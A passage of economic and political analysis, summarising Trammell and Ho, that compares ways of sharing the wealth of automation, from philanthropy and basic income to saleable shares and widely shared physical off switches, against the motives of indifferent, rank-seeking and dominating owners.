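Most proposals for sharing the wealth of automation are less exotic. The choice is between paying people an income and giving them some of the capital that produces it, which Trammell and Ho compare to the argument about whether to give poor people cash or food stamps. The table follows their ranking, described earlier, from least control to most. It separates shares that people can sell from shares they can't. The last column, which is not theirs, lists the motives that each arrangement could probably withstand.

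| Arrangement | What people get | Who could take it away | Owners' motives it could withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Income | Each giver | Rank-seeking, if gifts bring honour |
| Basic income or free services | Income or services, and a vote | Whoever controls the government | Indifference and rank-seeking, while the state can collect taxes |
| State investment fund | Income, and ownership through the state | Whoever controls the state | Indifference and rank-seeking |
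| Personal shares, saleable | Assets and shareholder votes | Richer buyers, one sale at a time | Indifference |
| Personal shares, not saleable | The same | Whoever commands the machines that enforce the law | Indifference and rank-seeking |
| Machines with off switches | Assets and physical control | Anyone who can disable the switches | All three, if the switches work |

Indifferent owners are the easiest to deal with. They won't attack anybody's income, but they may forget about it, so the payments have to continue without their attention. Payments funded by taxes do, unlike gifts. A state fund also keeps collecting dividends if a company moves abroad, even though the move may let the company escape a tax. Where owners want land that other people are using, those people need legal title to it as well as an income.

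Rank-seekers can accept nearly all of these arrangements, provided that their rivals pay at the same rate. But if they compete by buying, each may try to own more companies or galaxies than the next, and people who hold shares they can sell would sell them one by one. Trammell and Ho give a reason to restrict such sales that would apply even if every seller chose wisely. In a world of self-replicating drones, concentrated ownership endangers everybody, so each person who keeps a share also protects others. They compare this to the American Founders' case for widespread gun ownership. Sellers ignore that benefit to others, so too many of them sell. An owner who cares how many times richer they are than the poor, and not just than their rivals, would resist every arrangement in the table, but the others could outvote or outbid that owner while the law still held.

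Owners who want to dominate others may be happy to give money away as long as they can stop whenever they like. They would favour philanthropy, or a basic income from a government they controlled, and might give more than anyone else. A promise of large payments is weak evidence of good intentions if the person making it could end them at will. A state fund offers little more protection against such a person, because anyone who seized the state would also control everyone's capital. Personal shares are harder to seize because millions of people hold them, but a ruler whose machines no longer obeyed the courts could disregard every shareholder's claim at once.

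Only physical control would still work against that ruler, and many people have to share it. Letting each person shut things down alone would be reckless. If any one of 1,000 citizens could shut down a power station and one in a hundred were spiteful, the station would almost never run. If shutting it down took 100 citizens, the ten or so spiteful ones couldn't do it by themselves, but a population that was losing its rights still could. AIs that refuse illegal orders would serve the same purpose, as would several countries strong enough to resist each other. Spreading power in these ways would also make it easier to fund shared aims.

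These protections have to be in place before anyone has sole command, as with limits on the rulers of oil states. Indifferent owners and rank-seekers have reason to agree early because each risks becoming a subject of whoever wins, and they would lose nothing they value if many people shared control of the switch. Trammell and Ho advise using such options before the range of politically feasible ones starts to shrink. For now, people's labour gives them bargaining power, and most of the likely owners don't know which of them would win.
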